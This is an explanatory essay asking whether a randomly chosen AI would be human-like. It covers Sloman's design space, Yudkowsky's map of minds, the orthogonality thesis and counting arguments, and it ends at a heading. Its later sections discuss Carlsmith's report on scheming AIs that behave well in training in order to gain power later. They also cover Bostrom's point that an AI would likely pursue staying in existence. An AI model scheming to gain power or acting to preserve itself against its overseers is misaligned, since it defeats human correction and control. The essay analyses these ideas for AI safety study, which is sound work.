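# Would a randomly chosen AI be human-like? The space of possible minds and how it is searched

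## What a space of possible minds is

The space of possible minds is the set of all designs that would count as minds, together with some notion of which designs are similar. It includes human and animal minds, minds that evolution could have produced but didn't, and every artificial intelligence that anyone might build. Aaron Sloman, a British philosopher and computer scientist, proposed in 1984 that researchers study its structure. People trying to predict what advanced AI will be like have since used the idea to ask how human-like it would be.

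On one view, human minds fill a tiny part of the space of possible minds, so a mind drawn from it at random would almost certainly be alien to us in how it thinks and what it wants. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, drew a map that reflects this view, with room for AIs too odd to count even as posthuman. The map is on the site Read the Sequences.

The opposite answer starts from the observation that nobody draws minds at random. Evolution alters existing creatures, and engineers alter existing machines. A process that works by small changes can reach only a connected and thinly filled part of the space. If AI developers start from human text and human ideas, the designs they can reach may be fairly close to human minds.

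### Designs as points in a space

Suppose someone designing a simple robot must decide whether it can model other agents, whether it can draw logical inferences, and whether it can put off a goal until later. If 1 means yes and 0 means no, each design is a string of three digits, and there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible designs, from 000 to 111. Two designs are neighbours if they differ in exactly one choice, so the neighbours of 000 are 100, 010 and 001. The eight designs can be drawn as the corners of a cube, with each edge joining two neighbours. The distance between two designs, measured along the edges, is then the number of choices on which they differ.

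With *n* binary choices there are 2ⁿ designs, each has *n* neighbours, and no design is more than *n* steps from any other. Twenty choices give just over a million designs. Three hundred give about 2 × 10⁹⁰, more than the usual estimate for the number of atoms in the observable universe, but at most 300 changes will turn any one of those designs into any other. So a space can be far too big to search completely and still have short routes across it. A real process may not be able to take those routes, though, because the designs along the way may not work.

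The three questions about the robot come from Sloman's list of properties for dividing the space of minds, which the computer scientist Yampolskiy (2014) reproduces in *The Universe of Minds*. The list also includes whether a system works serially or in parallel, whether anything can re-program it, and whether it has motives about its own motives. Some combinations make no sense (a system with no motives can't have motives about them), so parts of the space are empty. Properties can also vary by degree. Yampolskiy quotes Ivan Havel, who imagines a space with one axis for every conceivable ability. Some axes have a measured scale, some only an order from weaker to stronger, and some just the two values yes and no. Each person, animal or machine is a single point in this space.

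To place minds in a space, we have to choose which of their properties to describe, and that choice determines which minds are near each other. For example, two computer programs that differ by one character are close in code, but very far apart in what they can do if that character makes one of them crash. Conversely, two programs with no lines in common may behave identically. A claim that some AI would be "far" from us therefore needs to specify whether it means far in mechanism, abilities, or wants.

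### Sloman's proposal

In *The Structure of the Space of Possible Minds* (1984), Sloman argued against looking for a single line between things with minds and things without them. The paper, which Ball (2022) quotes at length in *The Book of Minds*, starts from the ordinary observation that adults differ from infants, humans from chimpanzees, dogs and mice, and two identical computers from each other once they run different programs. Sloman wanted researchers to survey what all these systems can and can't do, and then to explain the differences by the kinds of software-like machinery inside them. He expected the space to have many discontinuities and many extremes rather than a scale from less mind to more, and wrote that it "is not a continuum, nor is it a dichotomy".

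In a later talk, *What sort of architecture is required for a human-like agent?*, Sloman (1996) contrasts smooth changes, such as a steady gain in processing speed, with discontinuous ones, such as the step from a purely reactive agent to one that deliberates. A reactive agent responds as soon as the conditions for a response hold, unless another reaction blocks it. It can't compare several possible actions before choosing one. Sloman suspects that insects are purely reactive. The step to deliberation is discontinuous because an agent either has some machinery for comparing possible actions or has none, and making the agent faster doesn't add that machinery.

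Still, it may be possible to cross a gap in abilities. If human ancestors were once purely reactive, evolution crossed this one, perhaps through modest changes to existing parts. Sloman treated which crossings are possible as a research topic, which he called trajectories in design space. A frog's egg turns into a tadpole and then a frog within one life, but he suspects that no treatment of the egg will turn it into a giraffe. He says he doesn't know whether a long run of evolutionary pressures could lead from frogs to giraffes, perhaps by going back through something like their common ancestor. The designs a process can reach depend on where it starts and what sort of changes it can make, which a list of possible designs doesn't show.

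By then Sloman had also paired design space with a space of *niches*, where a niche is a set of requirements that a design may meet well or badly. Several very different designs can satisfy the same requirements, and comparing designs usually yields a list of trade-offs rather than a single best design. In his account, the Turing test, which a machine passes if a judge can't tell its conversation from a person's, covers only a tiny part of niche space. A machine could pass it brilliantly, he thought, and still be unable to learn to fly an airliner safely.

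Sloman's list of what a human-like agent has to do includes finding food, avoiding predators and finding mates, as well as making plans, drawing inferences and noticing its own inconsistencies. The companies that build AI systems want them to plan and draw inferences, but don't need them to find mates. This gives some reason to expect AIs to be partly like us, but a weak one, because different designs can meet the same requirements.

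Researchers have mapped very little of the space of possible minds. Sloman (2010), in *An Alternative to Working on Machine Consciousness*, holds that the space of artificial designs is larger than the biological one because it has fewer constraints, and that researchers lack even a good set of concepts for comparing designs. Ball wrote in 2022 that the mapping had scarcely begun. There is therefore no survey to support confident claims about the proportions of this space.

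### Minds as programs

Yampolskiy tries to define the space precisely by treating every mind as software. He reasons that if materialism is true, an accurate enough simulation of a human or animal brain is possible and would be a mind. Such a simulation is a program, and any program is a string of binary digits, which represents a whole number. Each mind therefore has its own number, and the space of minds is the set of numbers whose programs show intelligence when given a physical or simulated body.

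He then shows that the set is infinite. A mind whose favourite number is *N* can be copied and the copy's favourite changed to *N* + 1. If one differing fact is enough to make a different mind, this can be repeated for ever. A second proof adds a delay after each step of computation, one nanosecond for the first mind, two for the next, and so on. The set is also *countable*, meaning that one could in principle go through the whole numbers in order and list every mind. But in practice, Rice's theorem, a standard result in computer science, rules out any general procedure for deciding from a program's text whether it has a given non-trivial property of behaviour, and being a mind looks like such a property. Yampolskiy gets round this by putting an arbitrary time limit on the check.

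Yampolskiy contrasts this infinite space with the roughly 100 billion humans who have ever lived. He says they are very homogeneous in body and brain and make up only a small subset of the whole. That is hard to dispute for the people who have existed, but the delay trick also works on a simulated human. Slowing her down by one nanosecond per step, then by two, and so on, produces an endless series of minds that reason as people do and want what people want, so there are infinitely many human-*like* designs too. Calling them a small share of the total requires a measure, a rule that gives each set of designs a weight, and Yampolskiy's numbered list does not include one.

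### Two senses of "human-like"

Murray Shanahan, a professor of cognitive robotics at Imperial College London, has used the space of possible minds mainly to think about consciousness. His paper *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (2025) reduces the space to two axes, human-likeness and capacity for consciousness, with a brick in the bottom corner. Chatbots built on language models (systems that produce text) are hard to place on this diagram. Their command of language is very human-like, but in other respects he finds them more exotic than a bee, an octopus or a cat, all of which have bodies and share an ancestry with us. For example, a language model produces text one *token* (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and its operators could pause the computation between two tokens for a week without changing what comes next. Nobody can do this to a working human brain. Shanahan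 has in mind systems of about early 2024, without tools or memory between conversations, so newer ones may be less exotic in some of these ways. He calls the diagram philosophically problematic and its purpose "purely rhetorical".

Part of the awkwardness comes from using one axis for several kinds of likeness. Two kinds matter most for predicting what an AI will do. A system is *human-like in cognition* if it represents the world and reasons about it much as humans do. It is *human-like in motives* if it wants and avoids much the same things as humans.

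A system could have the first without the second. Shanahan (2018), in *The Space of Possible Minds*, imagines an AI that clearly understands its surroundings but feels no emotion and cannot suffer. Put it in the kitchen with the cook. It sees a pan, a flame and a hand, it works out that the water will boil over and scald the hand, and it gets there by the steps that a person would take. It has no dread of burns, though, and no appetite for the soup. If its designers gave it the single aim of keeping the kitchen quiet, it would move the pan only when the hiss got too loud. (The kitchen and the aim are additions here; Shanahan's own interest was in which aspects of consciousness can come apart.)

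The case is imaginary, so it shows only that the combination is possible. Sloman's picture of an agent helps to explain why. In it, separate components called *motive generators* produce motives, while other components interpret the senses and make plans. An engineer could replace the generators in such a design without changing the rest. The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes the broader claim that a system can combine any level of intelligence with any goals, which Yampolskiy reports under its usual name, the orthogonality thesis. Neither the imaginary case nor the thesis shows how often systems that people actually build have one kind of likeness without the other. Dogs are close to the reverse of the imaginary case, since they share many of our wants but rather little of our reasoning.

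The word "alien" is also ambiguous. In *Xeno-Interpretability*, Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) distinguish several of its uses. A system can be alien in its capabilities, which is how they read *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026), an essay by OpenAI's chief scientist about machines with a non-biological origin and uneven strengths. A system can also be alien in its goals, or because it produces ideas that humans were unlikely to reach but can follow once they see them. Pierucci and colleagues focus on a stranger sense, in which a language model contains distinctions for which humans have no adequate concept. They argue formally that there are more possible distinctions than finite human descriptions could pick out, but concede that only experiments can show whether trained models use such distinctions.

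### How developers make present AI systems

Most of the AI systems discussed here are *neural networks*, which consist of many simple units arranged in layers. Each unit takes numbers from the layer before, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results, applies a simple rule to the sum and passes the outcome on. The weights, along with some similar adjustable numbers, are the network's *parameters*, and a large language model has billions of them. Engineers choose the arrangement of the layers, set the parameters to random values and let a training procedure adjust them.

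The first stage is *pretraining*. The network receives a stretch of text, mostly written by people, and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training procedure compares this prediction with the actual next token, calculates which direction to move each parameter to improve the prediction, and shifts all of them slightly that way. It repeats this an enormous number of times. Each complete setting of the parameters is a point in a design space, like the strings of ones and zeros above but with a finely graded number in place of each digit, and training moves through that space in small steps.

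*Reinforcement learning* usually comes later. The model produces whole answers or attempts at a task, which are scored by human raters, by a second model trained to predict what raters would prefer, or by an automatic check, such as whether code passes its tests. The training procedure then changes the parameters to make higher-scoring behaviour more likely. Pachocki says that in mid-2023 OpenAI saw the first results that convinced it that it could scale up the training of pretrained models to form their own chains of thought, the step-by-step working that a reasoning model writes out before it answers.

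Reinforcement learning does not require human text. Shanahan ran DQN, a DeepMind system that learns Atari games from scratch, and watched it play *Space Invaders*. For hours it moved the gunship about uselessly, but eventually it became very good. On many games, DQN reaches a human level or better. Yet its cognition was not human-like, because it showed none of the understanding that people bring to such a game, in terms of objects, movements and small rules about what follows what.

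A language model is trained on a large body of human writing before reinforcement learning, and researchers disagree about what that first stage produces. Pierucci and colleagues describe one proposal, the Persona Selection Model of Marks, Lindsey and Olah. It holds that pretraining produces a network that can simulate a great range of characters, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, whose beliefs and goals we can discuss in roughly human psychological terms. Marks, Lindsey and Olah also describe a rival hypothesis, the Shoggoth view, in which the underlying network is itself an agent that only plays the Assistant, and its own goals could be "alien or inscrutable".

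## The argument that a mind drawn at random would be alien

Yudkowsky published his map of minds in a short essay, *The Design Space of Minds-in-General* (2008). People had asked him what artificial intelligences would be like and what they would do. He called this a trick question because anyone who asks it assumes that AIs form a natural class, a group whose members are similar enough that facts about some are a good guide to the rest. Humans form such a class because we all share one brain architecture. He thought AIs need not form one, and compared having a word for them to having a word for everything that isn't a duck.

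Yudkowsky put all humans in a tiny dot on the map because, he argued, members of a sexually reproducing species can't differ too much from one another. Children receive a mixture of their parents' genes, so a complex organ that needs many genes to work together would keep failing unless nearly everyone carried the same ones. Around the dot he drew an ellipse of transhuman minds, which may be much smarter than us but are still people as we understand them. A larger region holds posthuman minds, which are anything a transhuman might grow up into. The rest of the sphere is minds-in-general. The sphere lies within a larger space of *optimization processes*, which steer towards some outcomes rather than others. He put natural selection in that outer space because it produces complicated organisms without being a mind.

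One commenter asked what Yudkowsky meant by a mind, since he had counted brains as minds, excluded evolution and left open whether AIXI was one. AIXI is a theoretical agent, defined by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, that no real computer could run. The answer affects the relative size of the human dot, because humans fill a smaller share of the sphere if it includes more kinds of optimization process.

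### Two to the trillionth power

The essay's numerical argument concerns minds whose complete specification fits in a trillion bits. Each bit has two possible values, so there are about two to the trillionth power such specifications, a number with some 300 billion digits. This is an upper limit on the number of minds, since many of the specifications would describe nothing that counts as a mind. A claim that all minds do some particular thing is false if even one mind doesn't do it, so Yudkowsky treats every mind in this collection as a chance for the claim to fail. Each is likewise a chance for the claim that at least one mind does the thing to be true. He concludes that we should resist saying either that all minds do something or that no minds do.

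He also thought people say such things because they imagine what they would do in the other mind's place and take the answer for a fact about minds. Or they imagine a mind doing something odd, think of their own reasons for not doing it, and decide that no such mind could exist. He recommended working out what a particular mind would do from how it is built.

*Mind design space is wide*, an entry on the reference site Arbital, restates the argument with a billion binary choices in place of a trillion bits. Unlike the essay, it adds that we can still ask what most minds are like despite the huge count, and that if most designs have some property we dislike, we may still be able to find an unusual design without it. So the count supports the existence of kind AIs as much as the existence of hostile ones.

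### Bostrom and the orthogonality thesis

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, likewise describes human minds as a small, fairly tight cluster in the space of possible minds. He compares the political theorist Hannah Arendt with the comedian Benny Hill. Their personalities seem vastly different to us because we judge difference against the range of people who exist. If their brains lay side by side, you might not be able to tell whose was whose, and under a microscope you would find the same layers, types of neuron and neurotransmitters. Bostrom grants in a footnote that differences which look small can have profound effects on function, so the comparison shows that the two are close in anatomy but not how close they are in thought and motive.

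He is mainly interested in motives. An evolved alien would probably care about some familiar things, such as food, injury, predators or its young, and a social one might resent free-riders or worry about its reputation. An AI need not care about any of this. Its only *final goal*, the thing it wants for its own sake, might be to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, calculate the digits of pi forever, or make as many paperclips as possible.

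The orthogonality thesis generalises from these cases. Bostrom writes that "intelligence and final goals are orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary." So an agent could, in principle, want almost anything, however clever or dim it is. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. His thesis therefore allows that an agent with bizarre goals may be irrational in some richer sense, or that there may be moral truths it fails to grasp. He also allows some exceptions. A very simple system might lack the memory for complex motives, and a clever agent with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay clever for long.

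The orthogonality thesis is about which agents are possible. Bostrom notes that it doesn't imply that engineers would find it easy to give a superintelligent system some arbitrary goal, or a goal that respects humans. In *General purpose intelligence* (2013), the philosopher Stuart Armstrong is more explicit about the limits. He defends the thesis that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goals, apart from unworkable ones such as a goal that takes five planets' worth of material to describe. This is narrower than the claim that intelligence and goals vary freely in any dynamic sense, which he does not try to show. Armstrong then argues that if humans can build human-level AIs at all, we could build them with an extremely broad range of goals. His argument doesn't establish which of these AIs we will build.

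Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis* separates a weak form from a strong one. The weak form is that for any goal an agent could feasibly pursue, some possible agent pursues it. The strong form is that such an agent doesn't have to be twisted or inefficient, because the only difficulty in building it is the difficulty of the goal itself. If aliens offered us a fortune for every paperclip, we would have no special trouble working out how to make a great many, and an agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake would have to answer the same practical questions. Arbital lists the size of the space of minds first among its arguments for the thesis, but warns that this argument is "exceptionally generic", since it would apply equally well to any other property of a mind.

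Bostrom says it would be easier to create an AI with a simple goal like making paperclips than one with human-like values. Commenters under Yudkowsky's essay disputed a similar claim. One of them, who worked at the Singularity Institute (the organisation where Yudkowsky did his research), suspected that a paperclip maker would be harder to build. He argued that an AI has no built-in concept of a paperclip, so its designers would have to convey shape, size, density and the ability to hold paper. Another commenter replied with instructions for bending a 10 cm wire into three half-circles, and a third proposed sampling a million real paperclips and keeping those most alike. The instructions are short only for a reader who already knows what a wire and a centimetre are, and the first commenter thought that an AI with that much grasp of human concepts could also follow a description of human values.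 Pretraining on human text gives a language model many such concepts, so Bostrom's ranking may not hold for such models, although a model can understand what people value without valuing it.

### A modest conclusion and a strong one

People have drawn two conclusions from this. The weaker one is that you shouldn't assume an AI will think as you do or want what you want. The stronger one is that an AI will almost certainly be alien in how it thinks or what it wants.

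The modest conclusion requires only that possible minds differ widely and that calling something an "AI" doesn't specify which of them it is. *Bostrom on Superintelligence (1)* (2014), a guide to Bostrom's later book on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions, draws only this conclusion. According to the guide, superintelligences "could" occupy far more alien regions of the space of possible minds than we do, and there is "no guarantee" that wisdom and benevolence come with intelligence.

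Yudkowsky went further in December 2008, in *Disjunctions, Antipredictions, Etc.* He describes a man who put his chance of winning the lottery at fifty-fifty, because either he would win or he wouldn't. The man had spread his belief evenly over two descriptions, when he should have spread it evenly over millions of combinations of balls, of which only one wins. Saying "You won't win" only moves belief out of a tiny region that had held too much of it, though to him it sounds like a bold forecast. Yudkowsky calls this an *antiprediction*. His example about minds is that if we meet aliens, they won't have a sense of humour. This sounds to us like an oddly specific forecast, but he says he is only predicting that a point in the space of minds will lie outside the narrow part that contains humour.

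Critics took the Singularity Institute to be applying the same reasoning to AI. Ben Goertzel (2010), an AI researcher, set out what he called the Institute's Scary Idea. Unless its makers had proved its design friendly, an advanced AI would probably improve itself very fast, and would then probably have an architecture "drawn from the vast majority of mind-architectures" that don't fit human values well enough to keep us happy or even alive. Goertzel thought that the argument made sense if you accepted its premises, which he did not. The words are a critic's summary, but they show how the strong conclusion works. It needs at least three premises that the modest one does not:

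1. There is a correct or at least a reasonable measure on the space of minds.
2. By that measure, human-like minds take up a tiny share.
3. The chance that AI developers arrive at a given kind of mind is roughly equal to its share.

A lottery meets all of these conditions. The rules fix the list of combinations, a ticket covers one of them, and the machine mixes the balls so that each combination is equally likely. But nobody has specified a probability distribution over possible minds, and AI developers don't pick designs at random.

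### Shared parts and shared designs

To illustrate how different minds could be, Yudkowsky wrote that you might have more in common with a petunia than one AI design has with another. You and a petunia both have ATP synthase, a tiny rotating machine that makes the molecule cells use to carry energy. It is essentially the same in animals, plants and bacteria, and has changed little in two billion years. Evolution conserves a gene once many others depend on it, because a mutation in it tends to break everything that relies on it.

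Phil Goetz, a commenter, agreed that the space of possible minds is very large but rejected this argument for it. He said that ATP synthase is a building block, and that life on Earth builds very different things from roughly one set of Lego bricks. In his parody of the argument, every document in English contains the word "the", which has hardly changed since the seventeenth century, so a novel from one country and a novel from another might resemble each other less than *Hamlet* resembles a restaurant menu. But sharing that word gives *Hamlet* and the menu very little in common.

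Another reader asked why two works from different cultures couldn't be as different as *Hamlet* and a menu. The reply was that they "could be, but usually aren't", and that world literature is a valid category. Yudkowsky had written only that two AI designs *might* be less alike than you and a petunia, which may well be true. Claiming that they usually will be requires knowing something about how AI designs come about, and ATP synthase has no bearing on that.

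A defender of the essay found a better argument in the example. Evolution preserves working parts because other parts come to depend on them, so living things continue to resemble one another. On this reading, AI designers have no such constraints and can start from scratch, so their products won't form a natural class. This is the right kind of reason, because it concerns the process that produces the designs. But the essay gives no evidence about whether engineers do start from scratch.

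Goetz's point also counts against anyone who hopes for human-like AI. If shared parts don't show that two organisms have similar designs, they don't show that a brain and a neural network do either. Both consist of many simple connected units, but that alone is very weak evidence that they think alike.

### A property that no mind has

A second objection is that a universal claim about minds can be true however many possible minds there are. A commenter under the essay pointed out that no mind specifiable in a trillion bits solves the *halting problem*, the task of deciding, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop or run for ever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this without error, so the generalisation holds despite having two to the trillionth power chances to fail.

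Suppose each of *N* minds has an independent chance *p* of being a counterexample to some generalisation. The generalisation then holds with probability (1 − *p*)ᴺ. If *p* is one in a billion and *N* is ten billion, that is about 1 in 22,000, so a generalisation about a large number of minds can be very likely to fail even when each mind is very unlikely to be a counterexample. But if *p* is zero for every mind, the probability is 1 however large *N* is. We need to know that a property can vary before we can learn anything about it from the number of minds. The commenter thought the counting argument works for a property that corresponds to one particular bit of the specification, which some minds will have set to 1 and others to 0. It isn't convincing for higher-level properties, which depend on many bits.

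The commenter admitted that we learn little about minds in particular from the halting problem, since nothing else can solve it either. He therefore offered a second generalisation, that no mind stays in exactly the same state whatever input it receives. Rocks, he said, do not share this property. It is also close to part of what we mean by a mind, and Yudkowsky had already complained about people who dismiss strange minds as not minds "by definition".

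Someone else replied that Yudkowsky had qualified his claim. The essay does claim only that some mind has "almost any kind of logically consistent property you care to imagine", and a program that solves the halting problem isn't logically consistent. The qualification saves the claim about which minds exist, but it also means we must first show that a property is consistent, by some argument other than counting. Even a consistent property may be very rare or almost universal. The whole collection has two to the trillionth power members, but we can't infer from that how many are human-like.

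### Why independence matters

The premise that human-like minds make up a tiny share of possible minds usually appeals to people because humans have so many traits that hardly any mind seems likely to match them all. Suppose that being human-like means matching humans on 100 yes-or-no traits, and that a random mind has an even chance of matching each one, independently of the others. The probability of matching all 100 is then 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 8 × 10⁻³¹. Even the probability of matching at least 80 is less than one in a billion.

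Now suppose that five design choices fix all 100 traits, twenty each. Each choice again has an even chance of going the human way. If it does, the mind matches us on all twenty of those traits, and otherwise it matches on none of them. The probability of matching on all 100 is now (1/2)⁵ = 1/32, or about 3%. The probability of matching on at least 80 is the probability that at least four of the five choices go the human way, which is 6/32, or about 19%. Each trait still has an even chance of matching, and the average number of matches is still 50. The probabilities have changed only because the traits are no longer independent.

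A probability of 1/32 is still low, but evidence can overcome it. If we learned something about an AI that was 31 times as likely to be true of a human-like mind as of any other, the AI would be as likely to be human-like as not. Starting from 2⁻¹⁰⁰, that ratio would have to be about 10³⁰, and we rarely have evidence that strong about anything.

Nobody knows how many independent choices lie behind the traits we think of as human, but some traits plainly go together. In Sloman's account of agents, the step from reacting to deliberating adds machinery for comparing possible actions. An agent with this machinery can make a plan, reject a bad plan and choose the better of two good ones. These abilities would be three entries on a list of traits, but they come from the same machinery. A commenter on the antiprediction essay raised a related worry about defining a space whose axes are traits such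 as humour. We can't tell from such axes what components there are or what they can do, so we can't tell which combinations anyone could build.

The even odds are also an assumption. If a random mind has a 90% chance of matching each trait, and the traits are still independent, it has about a 1 in 38,000 chance of matching all 100. At 99% per trait, that chance is 37%. Carl Shulman, commenting on Yudkowsky's forecast about humourless aliens, gave a reason to expect odds above a half for some traits. He argued that traits useful to many kinds of mind will be common, and that humans probably have a good portion of the common traits. Rhyme, for example, helps any creature remember a poem if one word reminds it of others that sound similar, even though rhyme looks like a human quirk. Another commenter replied that there are probably many other ways to solve the problems that humour solves, and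 that it is hard to see what a mind with no social life would gain from humour.

### Which conclusion survives

Yudkowsky's defenders can fairly reply that he never claimed the first AIs would be random points in the space. In the 2008 essay, he warns against generalising about all minds and doesn't discuss how developers choose among them. The orthogonality thesis is likewise about which agents can exist. Yudkowsky has also agreed that a forecast needs more than a claim about what is possible. In a comment on the economics site Econlib (2016), he accepted that possibility alone means nothing and that "only probabilities matter".

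This reply fits the antiprediction about humour less well, because there he did base a confident forecast on how small a region of the space is. He described such forecasts as close to a *maximum-entropy prior*, a starting estimate that spreads belief as evenly as the known facts allow. That may be a reasonable starting point for aliens nobody has met, but we know a good deal about who makes AIs, from what materials and for what purposes, and we can make a better estimate by using those facts.

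None of these objections refutes the modest conclusion. Goetz accepted that the space is very large, the halting problem rules out only what no machine can do, and correlated traits make a human-like mind less improbable but not safe to assume. The strong conclusion does not follow from the size of the space. It could still be true, but its supporters would have to show that the methods people actually use to build AIs lead mostly to alien minds. Jacob Cannell, another commenter under the essay, expected those methods to lead to a small region around present human minds.

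People who worry about AI don't have to rely on the strong conclusion. In 2016, Yudkowsky explained on Econlib why it would be hard to give a superhuman AI the right aims, using two comparisons that don't involve a random draw. He compared the task to launching a rocket, where extreme stresses make ordinary engineering practice inadequate, and to sending a probe to Neptune, where the design has to work the first time and tests on Earth can't fully reproduce the conditions of the voyage.

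Bostrom suggests three ways to predict what a superintelligence will do, and none of them involves drawing a mind at random. If its designers are competent, we can expect it to pursue the goal they chose. If they copied it from a human brain, it may inherit human motives, though the copying or later enhancement could corrupt them. Whatever its final goal is, it will probably have reason to pursue some of the things that help with almost any goal, such as staying in existence. The first two predictions depend on how the AI was made.

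In a 2012 discussion of the essay, the commenter wedrifid made the point with the example of an AI that tortures simulated people. He wrote that the odds of getting one are "almost entirely unrelated" to the proportion of possible minds that are like this, because someone might build one on purpose or make a comparatively tiny error while trying to build a friendly AI.

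## What "at random" can mean, and what counting designs can prove

The strong conclusion needs a measure on the space of minds, and two reasonable measures can assign very different probabilities to the same behaviour. Suppose a design is a string of ten binary digits, so there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 designs. The 512 strings that start with 0 all behave the same way, which we can call A. Each of the 512 strings that start with 1 behaves in a unique way, so there are 513 behaviours in total. The probability of A is 1/2 if all the strings are equally likely, but 1/513, or about 0.2%, if all the behaviours are equally likely.

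Both calculations are correct, but they describe different procedures. Someone who tosses a coin for each of the ten digits will get A half the time. Someone who writes the 513 behaviours on cards, shuffles them and draws one will get A about once in 513 tries. Someone who starts from 0000000000 and changes only the last few digits will get A every time. The phrase "a random design" could refer to the result of any of these procedures.

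When there are infinitely many designs, as on Yampolskiy's list, which gives every mind a whole number, we can't give every design the same probability. The probabilities have to add up to 1, but they would add up to infinity if each mind had the same positive probability, and to zero if each had a probability of zero. We also can't read a proportion off the list, because the answer depends on the order, and two lists can contain exactly the same minds in different orders. If human-like minds alternate with alien ones, about half of any long stretch is human-like. If 999 alien minds follow each human-like one, the share is about one in a thousand.

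### The principle of indifference

People who know nothing about how a possibility comes about often use the *principle of indifference*, giving every possibility the same probability unless they have a reason to favour some. This works for coins and dice, but we can usually list the possibilities in more than one way, as with the strings and the behaviours, and equal probabilities on one list mean unequal probabilities on another.

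Bertrand's paradox is the standard illustration, and *Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026), an online forum post, applies it to forecasts about AI. A triangle with equal sides sits inside a circle, with its corners on the edge. A chord, which is a straight line joining two points on the edge, is drawn at random. How likely is the chord to be longer than a side of the triangle?

- Choose both ends of the chord at random, and turn the triangle so that one corner sits at the first end. The chord is longer than a side only if the second end falls between the other two corners, on a third of the edge. The probability is 1/3.
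- Choose a random radius and a random point along it, and draw the chord through that point at right angles to the radius. The chord is longer if the point lies in the inner half of the radius. The probability is 1/2.
- Choose a random point inside the circle and make it the midpoint of the chord. The chord is longer if the point lies within a circle of half the radius, which has a quarter of the area. The probability is 1/4.

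Each method spreads its choices evenly over something different, and we can't work out which one to use from the meaning of "random" alone. We would have to find out how the person with the pencil draws chords.

In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) argue against an argument of this kind about the motives of future AIs. They hold that the principle of indifference is false in general. A falling die can turn to any angle, so indifference over angles predicts that dice will often land on a corner, which they almost never do. If we divide the possibilities more coarsely, into "it happens" and "it doesn't", every event has a probability of 50%, which was the mistake of the man with the lottery ticket. They point out that a die lands on each face a sixth of the time because people make dice to do that.

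Some such principle is hard to do without, though. If all we know is that one of a thousand people in a town committed a murder, it would be strange to suspect the first name in the phone book more than the second. The philosopher Michael Huemer, whom Belrose and Pope quote, proposes a repair for cases where one thing explains another. We should assign equal probabilities to the possibilities for the thing that explains, then use those to calculate the probabilities for the thing it explains. In the ten-digit example the string determines the behaviour, so his rule gives A a probability of 1/2. Belrose and Pope don't accept the repair. We also can't apply it until we know what explains what, and people disagree about that in the case of an AI's goals.

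### Weighting designs by simplicity

Theorists often use a simplicity-weighted measure, which weights each behaviour by the programs that produce it. If a computer reads its program one binary digit at a time and a fair coin supplies each digit, any particular program *L* digits long has probability 2⁻ᴸ. A behaviour's weight is the total probability of all the programs that produce it. The shortest program usually contributes a large part of that total, so people approximate the weight as 2⁻ᴸ, where *L* is the length of the shortest program, known as the behaviour's *Kolmogorov complexity*. A behaviour whose shortest program is ten digits longer than another's gets about a thousandth of the weight.

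In the ten-digit example, the computer needs to read only the initial 0 to produce A, so the shortest program for A is one digit long and has a weight of 1/2. Each of the other behaviours needs all ten digits and has a weight of 1/1,024. Counting strings gives the same values because any short program leaves the remaining digits free, and each way of filling them in gives another string with the same behaviour.

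The measure depends on the programming language. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023), a report on whether AIs will behave well in training in order to gain power later, notes that people often dismiss this problem because changing the language adds at most a constant to the length. Any general-purpose language can run programs written in another if we put a translator in front of them. If the translators between two languages are 1,000 digits long, a behaviour's complexity can differ between the languages by at most 1,000 digits. That difference is small for a program of several billion digits, but it can change the behaviour's weight by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰¹. Carlsmith says he doesn't know when such constants matter.

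An extreme case shows that they can. We could invent a language in which the single digit 0 is a program meaning "simulate this particular human brain", and every other program starts with 1. At least half of the total weight would then go to a human mind. Nobody would choose such a language, but the definition allows it. Requiring a language that gives short programs to likely behaviours would be circular, because we would need to know what is likely before we could measure simplicity. Carlsmith warns against this circularity, as do Belrose and Pope. Carlsmith also notes that a general bias towards short programs isn't much of a discovery, because any probability distribution over infinitely many programs has to give almost no probability to nearly all the long ones.

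### What a large body of human text changes

A program can be much shorter if it can refer to existing data. The *conditional complexity* of a thing, given some data, is the length of the shortest program that produces the thing when the computer also has the data. A program that explained the meaning of "honesty" from scratch would be long. But if the computer already has an unabridged dictionary of about 500,000 words, 19 binary digits are enough to point to the right entry, since 2¹⁹ is 524,288.

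The same goes for minds. A program that builds a human-like mind from nothing has to specify how people see objects, what frightens them, how they argue, and much else that comes from evolution and culture. A program with access to a large body of human writing can extract much of this from the text, so it needs far fewer digits. Nobody has measured either program's length, and no general method could calculate them exactly. But every digit saved doubles the weight, so saving only 100 digits multiplies it by 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, which exactly cancels the 100 independent coin tosses that made a human-like mind look so improbable earlier.

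Human text also makes some other minds easier to specify, such as a system that predicts what people will write but wants none of the things they want, or the villain of any well-known novel. So the text gives human-like cognition a large advantage over cognition unrelated to ours, but the advantage it gives human-like motives is less certain, because once a system has the concepts, "pursue what these people value" may be hardly any shorter than "pursue paperclips".

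Carlsmith uses this reasoning against the idea that training will favour AIs with strange goals because strange goals can be simpler. All the models he compares would already have concepts such as honesty and reward, so a goal only has to point to one of them. If a model has 2⁵⁰ concepts, about a million billion, an address of 50 binary digits is enough to pick out any of them. At one parameter per digit, a simpler goal could save at most around 50 parameters, or one twenty-billionth of a trillion-parameter model.

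That is a tiny saving in storage. Under the simplicity-weighted measure, though, a 50-digit difference changes a model's weight by a factor of 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵. Carlsmith can treat the saving as small because he thinks simplicity matters mainly by freeing parameters for other uses. He reads Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, as imagining that training picks a model with probability proportional to its simplicity. If "proportional" means a weight of 2⁻ᴸ, a 50-digit difference would be decisive. To choose between these views, we need to know how simplicity affects which model training picks.

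### Carlsmith's counting argument

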